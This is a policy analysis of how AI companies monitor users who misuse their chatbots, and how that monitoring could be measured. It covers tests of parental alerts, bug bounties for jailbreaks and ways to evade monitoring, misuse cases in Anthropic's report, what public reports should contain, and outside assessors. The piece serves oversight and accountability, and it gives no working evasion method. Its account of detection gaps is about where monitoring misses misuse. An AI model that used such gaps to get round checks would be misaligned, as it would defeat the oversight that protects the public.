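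Outsiders can run such tests without the company's help. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but received no parental alerts. The test concerned user welfare rather than misuse, and alerts might be likelier on accounts with a longer history. By the rule of three, the true alert rate for accounts like these is still probably below a quarter. A small number of tests can therefore expose a bad detector, but it takes thousands to show that a detector rarely misses anything.

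Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, could cover ways to evade monitoring as well as jailbreaks. They help find gaps but are a poor measure of them, because the number of reports depends on how much the company pays and how many people take part. They also attract some criminals. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

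Outside tips provide better evidence about what monitoring misses. Anthropic's September report describes how the company found each of the nine influence operations it covers. Two came from tips, one from INPACT about the Central African Republic and one from OpenAI that led to a Kenyan account producing fake grassroots posts. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection and investigations. These counts don't give its overall detection rate, because nobody knows how many operations both Anthropic and the tipsters missed.

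A company could roughly estimate its recall by checking how many of the operations that outsiders report it had already found. If outsiders report 20 real operations and the team had already found 5 of them, its recall is around 25% for operations of that kind. The estimate probably doesn't apply to private frauds or lone planners, because journalists and researchers would rarely notice them.

The company can do a similar check when the police ask for a suspect's data or a crime becomes public. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after her name became known. For each account found this way, the company could record whether anything had flagged it, whether a person had read it, and what that person decided. These cases depend on the police knowing or suspecting that someone used a chatbot, so they will include more shootings than romance scams.

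### How long disrupted operations ran

Companies mostly publish counts of bans and descriptions of operations they have stopped. These show that the monitoring team is active, but not what share of misuse it catches. A rise in bans could mean better detection, more misuse, or one reseller opening thousands of accounts. Anthropic itself says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse."

Some of those cases do include information about time:

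| Operation | What Anthropic reports about its timing |
|---|---|
| Break-ins using a customer's stolen API key | About three weeks on one key |
| French-speaking activist's hacking campaign | A month on stolen keys |
| Bird flu research from an unsupported region | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
| Reseller whose customers included an orthopoxvirus researcher | Tens of thousands of messages in a matter of days |
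| Russian drone-swarm software | Began in mid-May 2026, so at most three and a half months |
| Alibaba's distillation campaign | Over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 |
| Platform serving virus researchers | Banned in May 2026, but its operator regained access within days |

The delay seems to have been longer in another case. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the ban apparently came at least 11 weeks after that fairly obvious sign. Anthropic still describes the disruption as early, because the network had not yet built a real audience.

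A few weeks can be a long time in a hacking case. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters took roughly three hours to go from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Anthropic usually doesn't say when a classifier first flagged the account behind an operation, so readers can rarely tell why the operation lasted as long as it did. If it lasted three weeks, there may have been no alert, or an alert may have waited in a queue while reviewers worked on something else.

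Average duration can also get worse when monitoring improves, because it includes only the operations a team has found. If a better detector uncovers an operation that has been running for nine months, the average rises even though the team has fixed a blind spot.

### What a useful public report would contain

OpenAI described the stages of its process in April: automated flags, human review, escalation, bans, appeals and referrals. A useful report would give a number for each stage, separately for fraud, hacking, violence and other types of harm. It would also include:

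- the typical wait between a flag and a decision, the wait for the slowest tenth of cases, and the number of flags that nobody opened
- the error rates that a second team found when it rechecked random samples of bans and dismissals
- the size and results of any samples of unflagged conversations
- the results of red-team exercises, including the failures
- the number of serious incidents that the company later traced to an account, and how many of those accounts it had already flagged
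- the number of referrals that the police found useful, where they are willing to say
- any changes in models, rules or definitions that make the figures hard to compare with earlier ones

OpenAI has promised part of this. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, it will address violence prevention and other community safety issues, how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to them, and how effective its safeguards are. It will also include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data," but Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to any particular metric, such as bans or referrals by country.

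OpenAI's promise to cover effectiveness is encouraging, since counts of bans and referrals can't measure it. But OpenAI will decide which data are relevant, and examples it chooses would have the same weakness as Anthropic's case studies. The most informative addition would be a few cases that OpenAI missed, with an explanation of where the monitoring process failed in each.

The first report will also cover a period in which the safeguards changed. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes measures that OpenAI announced on October 30 and planned to introduce within weeks. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. If violent conversations become shorter in December, classifiers may flag fewer messages even if just as many people are planning violence.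 Readers could see that drop in monthly figures but not in a six-month total.

Companies may worry that detailed figures would help offenders. That concern justifies withholding recall for a particular kind of weapon request, or the exact score that triggers an alert, but it does little to justify withholding waiting times or error rates for broad categories. Reputation is probably the bigger obstacle, because a company that searches hard for misuse it missed and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches. Publishing would be easier if every company had to use the same definitions and report how hard it had looked.

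### Outside assessors

An outside assessor could review private cases that a public report has to leave out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems." The arrangements include a secure workspace at OpenAI, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

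"Monitoring systems" could mean systems that watch users, OpenAI's own AI agents, or both. These four organizations are best known for studying how models behave and what happens inside them, so the handling of dangerous users may not be their first priority. Assessing that would also require different skills, such as judging whether a reviewer was right to dismiss a violent story.

An assessor examining misuse monitoring should choose the cases, because a company might unintentionally select its best work. The assessor could have experienced reviewers re-judge a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the original decisions. They could also run the blind test suggested for the Tumbler Ridge account on many other accounts. If reviewers who didn't know the outcomes escalated most of the dangerous accounts and few of the others, that would be much better evidence that monitoring works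 than a large number of bans.
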